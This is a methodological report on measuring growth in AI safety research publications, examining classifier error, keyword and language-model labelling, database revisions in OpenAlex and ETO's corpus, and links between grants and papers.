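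Checking a random sample of AI papers by hand would show roughly what share are about safety. Sampling the papers that the classifier labelled as safety separately from the rest is more efficient. Suppose readers checked 400 labelled papers and found that 60% were about safety, then checked 5,000 unlabelled papers and found 20 that the classifier had missed. If the classifier had labelled 2% of all papers, the estimated share would be 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 0.4% = 1.6%, give or take about 0.2 points. The unlabelled sample has to be larger because missed papers are rare, and a few in the sample represent thousands in the database.

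The data for this test are already public. ETO's corpus is closed, but ETO releases its labels for works in OpenAlex, and CSET posted a file of them in October 2025 (CSET, 2025). An analyst could draw both samples from that file, read the papers against ETO's written definition and publish the result. Two people should read each paper, because one strict or lenient reader could shift the result by more than the sampling error.

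### When the error rates change over time

The next table shows how much wrong labels could distort ETO's growth figure. It starts from the yearly counts that ETO's totals imply, about 2,200 papers labelled as safety research among 130,000 AI papers in 2017 and 9,100 among 287,000 in 2022. It then applies the same correction to estimate the true number of safety papers under different assumptions.

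| Recall, 2017 and 2022 | False-positive rate, 2017 and 2022 | Safety papers, 2017 | Safety papers, 2022 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80% | 0, 0 | 2,750 | 11,400 | 4.1 |
| 80%, 80% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 1,950 | 9,600 | 4.9 |
| 80%, 80% | 1%, 1% | 1,140 | 7,900 | 6.9 |
| 80%, 65% | 0, 0 | 2,750 | 14,000 | 5.1 |
| 65%, 80% | 0, 0 | 3,400 | 11,400 | 3.4 |
| 80%, 80% | 0.5%, 1.5% | 1,950 | 6,100 | 3.1 |

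The same published counts are consistent with true growth of anywhere from threefold to sevenfold. A constant false-positive rate makes growth look smaller than it is, as in the earlier invented example, and so does falling recall. Rising recall or a rising false-positive rate makes growth look larger.

Analysts call such changes drift, and there are good reasons to expect it here. Recall can fall when researchers coin terms that the rules don't contain. The corpus's log of major changes lists no update to the safety classifier since the Almanac opened in May 2023, and the field's vocabulary has changed since then. In the three-conference study, work on scheming, on monitoring and on evaluating dangerous capabilities barely existed in 2020–2022 and now comes to 142 papers. Many of their abstracts surely also contain "safety" or "alignment", so the loss may be small, but ETO has published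 no scores by year that would show how large it is.

The opposite error is easier to document, because searches for current terms miss older papers. A 2026 history of the field counted the arXiv papers that match search phrases for each of 23 research directions. The phrase "agent foundations", a name for mathematical research on idealized decision-makers, barely appears on arXiv before 2024, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up that work in 2013. "Scalable oversight" also appears later than the work it describes. A count based on such phrases is too low in the early years and therefore overstates growth.

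Precision falls when papers that aren't about safety use safety terms. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. It began largely as safety research. The same history found 25 arXiv papers on it and closely related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when companies routinely used it to tune commercial chatbots. A paper that uses the method to make a chatbot's summaries more readable may well describe this as "aligning the model with human preferences". ETO's definition includes alignment with human values and intentions, so a classifier trained on papers from before the boom could easily accept it. In Roytburg and Miller's set, papers on "conservative" reinforcement learning were similarly mistaken for safety research. How often this happens in ETO's count is unknown.

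The rules that use the publication year are a more specific concern, because they could make the classifier more likely to accept a paper from 2022 than one from 2017 with the same abstract. ETO added these rules because the year seemed to help separate safety papers from others, and in its sample it probably did. But ETO filled part of that sample with recent papers from safety venues, and did not limit the general AI papers to recent years. Recent papers in the sample were therefore more likely to be about safety partly because of how ETO picked them, which would make a year rule look more accurate than it is.

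Suppose, hypothetically, that 3% of AI papers each year are borderline cases, and that the classifier labels 20% of them as safety papers in 2017 and 40% in 2022. This alone would raise the measured share of safety papers by 0.6 points, even if research topics didn't change. That would be 40% of the estimated rise over that period, from 1.7% to 3.2%. The real effect could be close to zero. ETO doesn't state how many of its 69 pattern rules use the year, or whether the final classifier takes the year as an input or only learns from labels influenced by the rules that do. If the classifier does take the year as an input, ETO could quickly measure the effect by changing the dates on a few thousand records and counting how many labels change.

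There is little doubt that AI safety research grew, because the conference studies used no rule about the year and found an even steeper increase under a narrower definition. Drift casts much more doubt on the size of ETO's growth figure than on its direction.

### Counting by keyword

Keyword searches take the least effort, and anyone can see how they work, but they fail in obvious ways. In the 2026 history, the word "interpretability" alone matched almost everything in general machine learning, because so many papers describe their models as more interpretable. Replacing it with narrower phrases, such as "mechanistic interpretability", cut the count severalfold. The narrower search found 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. A search for papers on truthfulness found mostly work on factual errors in chatbots, so the history left it out of the count for the whole field.

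Improving the search can also create apparent growth. The history's counts rose each time its search gained synonyms, and the history attributes much of the apparent jump to the wider search. Adding up the counts for each research direction inflates the total further, because a paper on training a model against written principles counts under both that heading and human feedback. The history therefore used a single combined search that counts each paper once. It found 351 safety papers on arXiv in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, an elevenfold rise. Over the same years, safety papers at the three conferences rose 24-fold, from 31 to 744. Both counts aim at roughly the same narrow subject, so the choice between them changes the growth estimate by more than a factor of two. Part of the gap is probably real, since research on AI safety reached arXiv before the big conferences accepted much of it.

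Analysts can also use keywords just to narrow the set of papers before a language model classifies them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and concluded that companies neglect the risks of AI systems in everyday use. They took papers from OpenAlex whose title or abstract matched terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". From these, they kept every paper that contained at least one word from a second list, which includes "safety" and "alignment" but also "evaluation", "testing", "control", "bias" and "risk". A language model then judged whether each remaining paper was about safety and reliability.

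The second list was broad. Strauss and colleagues report that it "roughly halved" the set of 9,439 papers and that the language model then removed about two-thirds of the remainder, leaving 1,178 safety papers. These descriptions are not quite consistent, but they imply that between 3,500 and 4,700 papers passed the keyword stage. Keywords alone would have put safety at 37% to 50% of generative AI research, compared with 12.5% after the language model's filtering, so the published figure depends largely on how that model classified papers. The main text names the model as OpenAI's o3-mini, but the appendix names o4-mini, so someone repeating the study would have to guess which was used.

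The denominator also has problems. The word "transformer" can mean equipment in an electrical substation, so a power-engineering paper from MIT could count as generative AI. A plainer problem is that the total may count safety papers twice. Strauss and colleagues list 795 safety papers and 6,104 generative AI papers from universities, and 383 and 2,157 from companies. The 9,439 total is the sum of all four numbers. If "all generative AI" already includes the safety papers, as its name suggests, the real total is 8,261 and the safety share is 14.3%.

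Even so, the two-stage design is sound. A loose first stage misses few safety papers, though it would miss one that used only the terms "jailbreaks" or "deception", which aren't on the list. The second stage then uses a more precise method that can distinguish a study of AI control from one of temperature control.

How a program divides the papers also affects what people conclude from them. Strauss and colleagues' model had to put each paper in exactly one of eight categories, and it put several papers on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear) under alignment instead of under risks in deployed products. This would have exaggerated the study's main finding, that companies neglect those risks. Strauss and colleagues noticed the problem and listed the papers separately.

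### Labels from language models

The two conference studies used language models, which can apply a written definition directly, without rules or a training set. This helps in measuring trends because every paper from every year gets the same instructions, and a model trained on recent text recognizes both old and new vocabulary. The analyst can also change the definition and rerun the count in a few days, whereas ETO would have to label papers again and write new rules.

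Companies withdraw language models after a year or two, and a successor given the same prompt may classify papers differently. If an analyst labels each new year's papers with the current model, a change of model can look like a change in the number of safety papers. Relabeling all the years with one model avoids this.

ETO has moved in this direction for newer subjects, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on large language models and chip design. In response to two successive prompts, the model summarizes each paper in one sentence, then classifies the paper from that summary. ETO also labelled a random sample of papers to evaluate the results for these subjects. The documentation for the safety classifier doesn't describe testing it on a labelled random sample, which would reveal its false-positive rate.

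### OpenAlex's topics

Counting the papers under an existing OpenAlex topic, instead of using a classifier, doesn't work well for AI safety, mainly because of how the topics were made. OpenAlex and Leiden University grouped papers that often cite each other, and each group became a topic. A language model wrote the topic names because, according to Leiden Madtrics' *An open approach for classifying research publications*, users of Leiden's earlier method usually wanted a single name rather than the five characteristic terms it gave each group.

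Topics built from citations follow communities of researchers who cite each other, and AI safety as ETO defines it crosses many of these communities. The list has topics for adversarial robustness, explainable AI and the ethics of AI, but it seems to have none for AI safety as a whole. Combining the nearest topics would include philosophical work on fairness, which ETO leaves out, and would miss alignment research that a program classified as language processing.

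The rule of one main topic per paper makes this worse. Borrego and Urbano describe an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China. None of its subject labels in OpenAlex relates to law, because the system picked up the activity and missed the legal side. Similarly, a paper on whether a tumor detector fails in unfamiliar hospitals would probably get a medical imaging topic. OpenAlex deliberately accepts this loss of recall in exchange for precision. Searching all three of a paper's topics recovers some of the missing papers, but the second and third often have probabilities close to zero.

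The measured accuracy of OpenAlex's topic labels depends on what counts as the right answer. Until October 2026, OpenAlex used a classifier trained to predict which citation group a paper belonged to. Its first choice was the correct group 53% of the time on average and 72% when all the information about a paper was available, according to *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024), which takes the figures from OpenAlex's own report. The replacement, a small language model trained on two million works labelled by a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, picks the topic that best fits the title and abstract. OpenAlex tested both classifiers against the choices of two AI judges that saw only the title and abstract. The new one matched the judges on 81.7% of works and the old one on 24.8%.

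The old classifier's scores of 24.8% and 53% are consistent because the two tests measure different things. A paper's citations may place it in a group whose name doesn't describe its abstract. OpenAlex acknowledges that the new test favors the new classifier. A fairer comparison uses arXiv papers, whose authors choose their own categories. The new classifier chose the right broad field for 83% of these papers, and the old one for 75%. That is a respectable improvement, but the 26 fields are as broad as medicine or computer science, and counting safety papers requires much finer distinctions.

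Alperin and colleagues, who included OpenAlex staff, asked in 2024 for tests of precision and recall against carefully checked data. Nobody appears to have run one for a subject like AI safety. Missing topic labels add to the uncertainty. Augustyn (2026) reported in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* that some works never get a topic and that a backlog left about 27% of records without one in February 2026.

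### Papers without a usable abstract

All these methods depend on text, and half the records in ETO's corpus have only a title. The published scores almost certainly don't apply to those papers. ETO's staff read titles and abstracts when they labelled papers, so the 79.8% recall was measured on papers that mostly had both.

A title may not show whether a paper is about safety. Strauss and colleagues list *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* among the main papers on sycophancy, but a paper on testing a chatbot's grammar could have the same title. Even a careful classifier could not reliably label the paper from its title alone. A keyword search for "evaluations" would find it, along with thousands of papers that have nothing to do with safety.

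Missing abstracts affect a trend if the share of papers without them changes over time. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of safety papers that have an abstract and 40% of those that don't. If 30% of safety papers lacked an abstract in the first year and 15% in the last, overall recall would rise from 68% to 74%, and the measured growth factor would be about 9% too high. The real shares of safety papers without abstracts are unpublished. They are probably lower than for the corpus as a whole, because much AI research appears on arXiv, which supplies an abstract for every preprint.

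Recent years can be undercounted too. According to OpenAlex, about 3 million abstracts for works from 2024 to 2026 did not reach its users until a repair in early 2026. A count made from OpenAlex before the repair would have found too few safety papers from those years.

Some abstracts exist but contain the wrong text. *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues* (Kim, Holst and Ginis, 2026) examined 10,000 randomly chosen English-language journal articles that OpenAlex lists as having an abstract. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 12% of the abstracts as unusable. The most common fault, in 29% of those cases, was too little content, often because OpenAlex had taken only the concluding sentences from PubMed. Others contained citation strings, a page from the wrong part of the paper, or the menus and buttons of a publisher's website. Many abstracts broke off at exactly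 200 characters, which suggests a length limit in the process that loads them.

The faults are less common in newer papers.

| Publication years | Articles checked | Unusable abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 2,142 | 20.5% |
| 2000–2009 | 1,923 | 11.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 3,581 | 10.8% |
| 2020–2025 | 2,354 | 6.5% |

A safety count that runs from the late 2010s into the 2020s spans the last of these improvements. If a classifier missed every safety paper with a faulty abstract, the improvement would make growth look about 5% faster than it was. The real effect must be smaller because classifiers can still use the titles, and because databases often take AI papers' abstracts from arXiv. Kim and colleagues did not sample preprints, but they expect preprints, like uncited and non-English papers, to have more faults than journal articles. That seems less likely for arXiv, where authors enter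 their own abstracts.

Their study also shows how much a count can depend on who does the labelling. Two human experts and two AI systems first judged the same 1,000 abstracts. One human rejected 6.8% and the other 23.1%, while the AI systems rejected 6.1% and 12.4%. The humans then discussed their disagreements and settled on 128 faulty abstracts. With instructions based on that discussion, the language model agreed with them on 96% of the 1,000. However, it rejected 30 abstracts that they had accepted and accepted only 10 that they had rejected, so its total of 148 was 16% too high.

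The correction that ETO's scores can't support works here because the 1,000 hand-checked abstracts came from the same random sample as the rest. The model's recall was 118 out of 128 (92.2%), and its false-positive rate was 30 out of 872 (3.4%). It rejected 12.05% of the full 10,000. The corrected rate is (12.05 − 3.4)/(92.2 − 3.4), or about 9.7%, which is nearer one in ten than the title's one in eight.

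## Counts that change when the database changes

An analyst who uses the same definition of safety, classifier and range of years can still get a different count a year later because the database has changed. Late records arrive, sources are added or dropped, and maintainers correct their data. The effect can be large. American authors had 40% of the world's safety articles in ETO's first release and 21% in its third.

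### Indexing lag

ETO calls its warning about the latest two years a rough and conservative rule of thumb. Earlier years are also incomplete, but less so.

Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, froze a copy of about 40 million records from PubMed, the main American database of biomedical papers, to test a program that spots fast-growing topics. PubMed's update files up to 6 October 2026 added 1.2 million records, replaced 1.3 million and deleted 2,326. Three months after the end of June 2025, PubMed already held 97.9% of the records it now has for that month. Even so, when Gracia ran the unchanged program on the updated records, it picked the same twenty topics for 2025 but ranked eight of them differently.

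Indexing lag makes a growing field seem to slow down. Suppose a field grows by 33% a year, roughly the rate that ETO's figures imply for AI safety, and a database holds 80% of the latest year's papers, 95% of the previous year's and all the older ones. Measured growth would then fall from about 26% in the previous year to about 12% in the latest.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
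| Papers published | 1,000 | 1,330 | 1,769 | 2,353 | 3,129 |
| Count made after year 3 | 1,000 | 1,330 | 1,681 | 1,882 | |
| Growth it shows | | 33% | 26% | 12% | |
| Count made after year 4 | 1,000 | 1,330 | 1,769 | 2,235 | 2,503 |
| Growth it shows | | 33% | 33% | 26% | 12% |

In each count, growth falls from 33% to 12%. In the count made a year later, the slowdown appears in year 4 instead of year 2.

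ETO's newest growth figures end in 2024, a year its warning covers because ETO updated the corpus in October 2025. If the corpus then held all the 2019 safety articles with American authors but only 90% of those from 2024, the true growth in American articles would be 84% instead of the published 66%.

*Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) compared the number of articles in OpenAlex from the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. It retrieved the data in May 2026, when OpenAlex had had more than a year to add articles from the older quarter but only a month or two to add those from the newer one. Because of this lag, the measured 1.4% growth in articles with several authors is probably too low. Lag can't explain the 22% growth in articles with one author, because missing articles in the newer quarter would make growth look smaller. The study recommends repeating the comparison once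 OpenAlex has corrected its most recent records.

If databases add safety papers as quickly as other AI papers, indexing lag barely affects safety's measured share of AI research. They may add safety papers sooner, since many appear first on arXiv, and the share in the latest year would then look slightly too high.

A database can also add a paper before filling in all the fields of its record. When Augustyn reported the missing OpenAlex topics, another user, Christos Petrou, replied that the gap began in October 2025, peaked in November, when he thought more than 80% of papers had no topic, and closed by January. Anyone counting safety papers by topic at that point would have seen a sharp, false drop within a month. OpenAlex puts the backlog it cleared in early 2026 at 17.9 million works, though its chief technology officer told users on 3 March that staff had added topics to 35 million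 that day. OpenAlex also reran its topic program on 1.27 million works that had gained an abstract. Such a rerun can change the count for a past year even if no papers are added or removed.

### Sources that disappear

Databases usually catch up after a lag, but not after losing a source. OpenAlex inherited most of its early data from Microsoft Academic Graph, which stopped at the end of 2021. OpenAlex counts that span that date therefore combine records from two collection systems. The arXiv gap described earlier ends at the same point.

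The best-documented case of a lost source distorting counts concerns China. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, examined an OpenAlex snapshot from June 2024. In it, China's English-language output climbed steeply from 2000, matched that of the United States in 2011, and then fell sharply until 2016. No other country among the ten largest producers showed this pattern. In Web of Science and Scopus, China's output rose steadily throughout.

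To test whether OpenAlex had assigned foreign institutions to China by mistake, Zheng and colleagues looked at the 301 institutions listed as Chinese that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016. They checked the 50 largest by hand, and all 50 were in China. They also tested whether OpenAlex's sources had changed, and found 4,506 journals with papers in 2011 but none in 2016. These journals accounted for about 41% of China's 2011 total, and 92% of their papers came from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest bibliographic database.

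CNKI supplied 60% to 70% of China's records in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011, about 35% in 2014 and almost none by 2016. Without those records, China's trend is smooth. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI restricted access for overseas users, though they could not see how OpenAlex or its predecessor collected the data. Most of the CNKI papers were not in English. In samples of those that OpenAlex had labelled English, 99% were in Chinese, probably because language detection was run only on translated titles and abstracts.

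The chart could have led a reader to report a crisis in Chinese science after 2011. The false decline ends before most counts of safety papers begin, but a history of AI research from 2010 onwards might include part of it. ETO's Merged Academic Corpus has had the same kind of loss. Earlier versions had better coverage of journals available only in China, but ETO, like many organizations outside China, lost access to them. Many Chinese-language articles have the English title or abstract that ETO's safety count requires, so the loss probably removed some that would have counted.

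ETO also chose to drop the commercial Web of Science as part of a move towards open sources, which cut the number of publications in its data by about 7%, according to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. ETO checked that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so each one's share of the total should have changed little. But ETO does not mention checking whether the loss was even across years, and an uneven loss would distort measured growth.

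In the same update, ETO replaced most of the affiliation data from its sources with the output of its own program, which identifies the institution and country from the affiliation text on each paper. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but ETO warned that some counts had fallen because it had corrected authors' countries.

### The falling American share

The table compares the American and Chinese figures in ETO's three releases. The article counts for the first two releases are the published shares multiplied by the published totals.

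| Years covered | American share | American articles | Chinese share | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12,000 | 12% | 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 13,500 | 12% | 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

The American share of the most highly cited safety articles fell just as steeply, from 58% to 44% to 30%.

The last American count is about 1,700 lower than the one before it, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in American output. Moving the window forward a year drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so 2024 should be a much bigger year than 2018, and the total should have risen.

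The size of the revision can be estimated from ETO's newest growth figures. If American output grew at a steady rate, it was about 1,500 articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, which implies about 1,360 in 2018. Replacing the 2024 count with the 2018 count in the new total gives an estimate of how many articles the new corpus would show for the old window. The same method works for China and, more roughly, for the world.

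| Safety articles, 2018–2023 | Published in the second release | Estimated from the third release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 13,500 | 10,700 | −21% |
| Chinese | 5,400 | 5,000 | −8% |
| World | 45,000 | 42,000–46,000 | −6% to +3% |

The change in the Chinese count is about what removing Web of Science would produce. The change in the American count is nearly three times as large, while the world total hardly moved. The most likely explanation is that most of the missing American articles are still in the corpus but no longer count as American. ETO's corrections to affiliations could have caused this. If removing Web of Science accounts for 7% of the American total, the corrections would have to account for about 1,900 articles, or 15% of the remainder. ETO has not published the corrections' effect on safety articles or on any single country, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

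The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, has no published explanation. If ETO's records had stayed the same between those releases, the second window would differ from the first only by losing 2017 and gaining 2023. The net gain was 15,000 articles, only 1,500 of them American, so the American share of safety articles would have fallen from 40% to less than a quarter in a single year, 2023. Missing country data for new papers could explain some of this drop, but it should have lowered the Chinese share too, unless Chinese output grew fast enough to offset the effect.

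In its commentary on the second release, ETO wrote that American authors of highly cited articles had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans and that the difference may not be meaningful, but its own figures show the American lead shrinking from 43 points to 27. The corpus's log of major changes lists new data sources in November 2023 and nothing comparable until October 2025, and it does not give any effect on counts.

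Part of the decline is probably real. The newest tables take all six years from one version of the corpus, and they show American output growing far more slowly than Chinese or Indian output. But a trend drawn from 40% to 21% includes the effect of the revisions as well as the real change. By the estimates above, the revision accounts for about six of the nine points lost between the last two releases, and the new window accounts for the other three.

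### OpenAlex before and after its rewrite

OpenAlex changed even more abruptly on 4 November 2025, when it switched all users to a complete rewrite of its system, called Walden. In *changing counts of papers linked to institutions?*, Sterligov (2025) describes running a script that counted the Technical University of Munich's papers in selected journals. The university's 2020 output was already fixed, but the script's count of its papers from that year in one journal went from 14 in June 2025 to 3 in the first days after the switch, then back to 14 on 10 November. In another journal, the count went from 9 to 4 to 5.

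Nick Haupka of the Göttingen State and University Library measured the change in *Walden* across all record types. For works published between 2018 and 2024, the number of records with a DOI rose from 60 million to 107 million.

| Where OpenAlex places the record | September 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 37.2 million | 37.6 million | +1% |
| Repository | 7.1 million | 45.4 million | +540% |
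| No source type | 6.9 million | 11.6 million | +68% |
| E-book platform | 6.5 million | 3.9 million | −39% |
| Book series | 1.49 million | 1.48 million | −1% |
| Conference | 1.33 million | 0.77 million | −42% |
| Catalogue of physical samples | 0 | 6.4 million | new |

Most of the repository increase comes from records that are new to OpenAlex. OpenAlex (2025) notes that the roughly 190 million works added in the rewrite, which come from all years, include datasets and software as well as papers. Part of the increase comes from relabelling. Priem (2026), in *Data update (repository source attribution fix)*, reported that 20.6 million works had gained a repository label two weeks before Haupka's second snapshot, because OpenAlex had been collecting them without recording where they came from. Some of these works were also new. Even if every record without a source type in September, and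 every record lost from the book and conference rows, had moved to repositories, those moves would account for only about 10 million of the extra 38 million.

The fall in conference records is probably due to relabelling, because databases seldom delete half a million papers and the number of records with no source type grew by far more than that. Haupka did not trace individual records, so where they went is uncertain. AI research relies heavily on conferences, so an analyst who filtered OpenAlex for conference papers could have mistaken a change of label for a collapse in AI research.

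Journal articles and reviews are the steadiest category. Their total rose by 1%, but the increase was concentrated in the later years.

| Publication year | Change in journal articles |
|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | between −0.1% and +0.2% |
| 2022 | +1.7% |
| 2023 | +1.7% |
| 2024 | +3.2% |

These small revisions noticeably change measured growth. The number of journal articles rose by 0.05% between 2021 and 2022 in the old snapshot and by 1.8% in the new one. Growth from 2018 to 2024 was 39% in the old snapshot and 44% in the new one. The gains begin in the first year after Microsoft Academic Graph closed, so some of the added articles may be ones that OpenAlex missed while building its own system.

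About 240,000 of the 366,000 added articles belong to what OpenAlex calls its expansion pack, a set of new records that it keeps separate until their data improve. Haupka included the pack, but ordinary OpenAlex searches leave it out. Two analysts using OpenAlex on the same day could therefore get different totals if one downloaded the whole database and the other searched it.

### Lost and restored affiliations

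Counts by country or institution were worse affected than world totals. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) covers 13.5 million articles in the journals of 25 publishers. In the September 2025 snapshot, OpenAlex listed an institution for 95% of the articles from 2023 but only 61% of those from 2025. After the rewrite, the figures were 84% and 54%, and 1.28 million fewer of the articles had an institution listed.

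Elsevier was the extreme case, with an institution recorded for only 6.3% of its 2025 articles after the rewrite. According to Jahn, Elsevier and Springer Nature do not send affiliations to Crossref, so OpenAlex has to find them elsewhere. Elsevier's share fell across all years, which suggests that the rewrite also had a technical fault. Author names were unaffected.

If a country's output doubled between 2023 and 2025, but OpenAlex could identify the country for 95% of 2023 papers and 61% of 2025 papers, measured output would grow by a factor of 1.28 instead of 2. The corpus can sometimes take missing affiliation text from The Lens or Semantic Scholar, but ETO's own program can't prevent the error if every source lacks the text.

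OpenAlex repaired much of the damage in 2026. It restored institutions for about 20 million works in the first quarter, and in August and September it updated the program that matches affiliation text to institutions. Sterligov and Andrey Lovakov compared the result with Scopus for 200 German institutions in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*. The update removed most of OpenAlex's apparent decline relative to Scopus in recent years. OpenAlex still had 6.8% fewer links between papers and institutions than Scopus in their sample, with a gap of 4.9% for 2020 and 8.2% for 2024.

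The remaining errors may matter more for safety research than for most fields. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports precision above 98% and recall above 90% for most academic institutions, but more serious errors for companies and small research institutes. Much research on the safety of frontier AI comes from these organizations.

### How to make a count repeatable

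A snapshot lets others repeat a count and can help the analyst tell a change in the field from a change in the data. Without one, the analyst may soon lose the means to do this. OpenAlex, for example, kept the old version of its database searchable only until the end of November 2025, and by mid-December it had taken down its tool for comparing the old and new versions. OpenAlex updates its free public snapshot every quarter and offers monthly ones only to paying subscribers, so a careful analyst downloads a copy and reports its date. Outsiders can't repeat ETO's counts this way because its corpus is closed.

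A snapshot also preserves errors. When OpenAlex updated its matching program, it told people who kept a copy to "reload it in full", and Lovakov and Sterligov want earlier studies that relied on affiliations to be redone with the corrected data. An analyst can keep the old copy, run the same analysis on the new one and publish both results. The difference shows how much the findings depend on the version of the database.

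Recomputing every year's count from one version of the database matters most for trends. ETO could settle most of the doubt about the American share by recomputing its 2017–2022 and 2018–2023 figures from the current corpus. Until then, it is safest to compare years within a single release.

Even within one release, journals and conferences can enter or leave the database. *Return of the solo author* (2026), a study of whether scientists work alone more often since generative AI arrived, therefore repeated its analysis on venues that OpenAlex had indexed continuously. The ranking of 26 fields by how much their trend changed in 2022 stayed similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.91 in two versions of the test. But arts and humanities switched from a fall in solo work to a small rise, so part of the apparent fall came from changes in which journals were indexed. This method can't correct for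 a venue that is largely missing throughout, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, for which OpenAlex listed 91 publications in 2020–2025 and Scopus listed 2,022.

Dropping the latest two years removes most of the lag, but an analyst who did this for safety research at the end of 2025 would have stopped at 2023 and missed nearly all of the rise in the three-conference study.

Analysts can use old snapshots to correct the counts for recent years instead of dropping those years. If a count made in early 2023 included 85% of the 2022 papers the database now holds, an analyst can divide an early 2026 count of 2025 papers by 0.85. This works only if the database's sources and labels stayed the same in between, which was not true of OpenAlex or ETO's corpus in 2025. Lists of accepted conference papers avoid the problem, because each is complete once the conference publishes it.

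## Tracing the effect of funding through publication records

Grants for AI safety grew over roughly the same years as the paper counts. Checking whether the funding led to the growth in papers requires links between grants and the papers they paid for. Bibliographic databases include such links, but these are much less complete than the records of the papers themselves.

### How a database connects a grant to a paper

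Most links between funding and papers come from the acknowledgements, where authors thank their funders. A program extracts the funders' names and matches each one to an organization. Web of Science has done this for years. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) report in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* that the share of its new papers with funding information rose from 5% in 2005 to more than 50% in 2021. OpenAlex began mining full text for funding information only in late 2025.

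Publishers can also include funder names, identifiers and grant numbers in the records they deposit with Crossref, which has had fields for them since 2013. The fields are optional, and a conference paper without a DOI has no Crossref record to put them in. Since June 2026 OpenAlex has also read the funding fields in DataCite, where arXiv registers its preprints. These are optional too, and depositors left most of them blank in the data repositories that OpenAlex checked for *Who funded this dataset?*

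Funders' grant lists show who received money and often how much. Since 2019 funders have been able to register a DOI for each grant, and Crossref's *From commitment to connection* counts more than 200,000 registered grants. A list can be matched to papers only if the funder collects publication details from its grantees or a program finds the grant number in a paper.

OpenAlex is combining all of this in a three-year project that began in September 2025 with $3.6 million from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. It now keeps a separate record, called an award, for each grant. OpenAlex's *Awards* reports about 17 million awards, drawn from Crossref, the life-science library Europe PMC and funders' databases. A full record has a title, amount, dates, lead investigator and list of papers, but many have little more than a funder and a grant number.

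Harrison and Demes report in *After Researchfish* that more than half of the awards have at least one linked output, which suggests that just under half have none. An award with no linked papers may have produced none, or OpenAlex may have failed to find them. In *Open funding metadata*, Kramer (2026) lists the funders whose grant data OpenAlex was taking directly in the spring. Most are national agencies, and none are philanthropic funders that specialize in AI safety.

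### How many links the databases find

The best test of completeness uses papers known to have a funder. In 2022, Hans de Jonge and Bianca Kramer took 5,004 publications that researchers had reported as results of grants from NWO, the Dutch Research Council, and checked whether each database had any funding information for them. *Funding metadata in OpenAlex* (Kramer and de Jonge, 2026) added OpenAlex to the comparison. Dalsgaard and colleagues instead checked every funder by hand, reading the acknowledgements of 250 papers from Web of Science and of subsets of 100 for OpenAlex and Dimensions.

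| Database | NWO papers with any funding information | Funders found in the hand check (recall) | Listed funders that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 83.1% | 73% | 96% |
| Dimensions | 81.1% | 60% | 86% |
| Scopus | 78.1% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAlex | 78.0% | 64% | 95% |
| Crossref | 67% | not tested | not tested |

The Dutch figures are generous because they count a paper if the database lists any funder at all. *The availability and completeness of open funder metadata* (de Jonge and Kramer, 2022) found that Crossref named NWO for only 53% of the papers and gave its correct identifier for 45%. The hand check is stricter, but its OpenAlex data came from September 2025, before text mining could have had much effect.

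Links to safety funders are probably less complete than either test suggests, because NWO is a large public agency and most specialist safety funders are small. Dalsgaard and colleagues matched nearly every funder name that appeared at least 1,000 times in Web of Science, but failed to match 73.5% of the names that appeared ten times or fewer. Some of those rare names are misspellings of large funders. Others are the names of small funders, which may be missing from the registries that OpenAlex uses.

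Text mining also covers some papers better than others. Among the Dutch papers, OpenAlex had mined 78% of those free on the publisher's website, but only 7% of those free only in a repository. Since arXiv is a repository, many safety papers were probably among the least likely to be mined.

Better links between papers and grants can look like more funding. OpenAlex reports having both a funder and a grant number for about 6% of journal articles from 2015 and about 15% of those from 2025. The share of articles linked to grants would therefore appear to grow 2.5-fold even if the same proportion of research had grants throughout. Comparing old and new versions of the database is even more misleading. Before the text mining began, *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found funder identifiers on only 6% of OpenAlex's African publications.

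### Money that leaves no trace in a paper

Even a perfect reading of the acknowledgements would miss much of the money behind safety research. For example, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A search for the old name alone would make its funding seem to dwindle in 2026.

Some papers may not mention Coefficient Giving under any name, because other legal entities award the grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several, including a public charity, donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend gifts) and the Good Ventures Foundation. OpenAlex's *Funders* describes a list of alternative names for each funder, which can include a former name. But OpenAlex doesn't record which funders belong to which parent organization, so it can't add up grants from related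 entities.

Fellowships add another step between donors and papers. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. A fellow who writes a paper may thank MATS without naming its donors. The paper is then linked to MATS but not to its donors, whose grants appear to have produced nothing.

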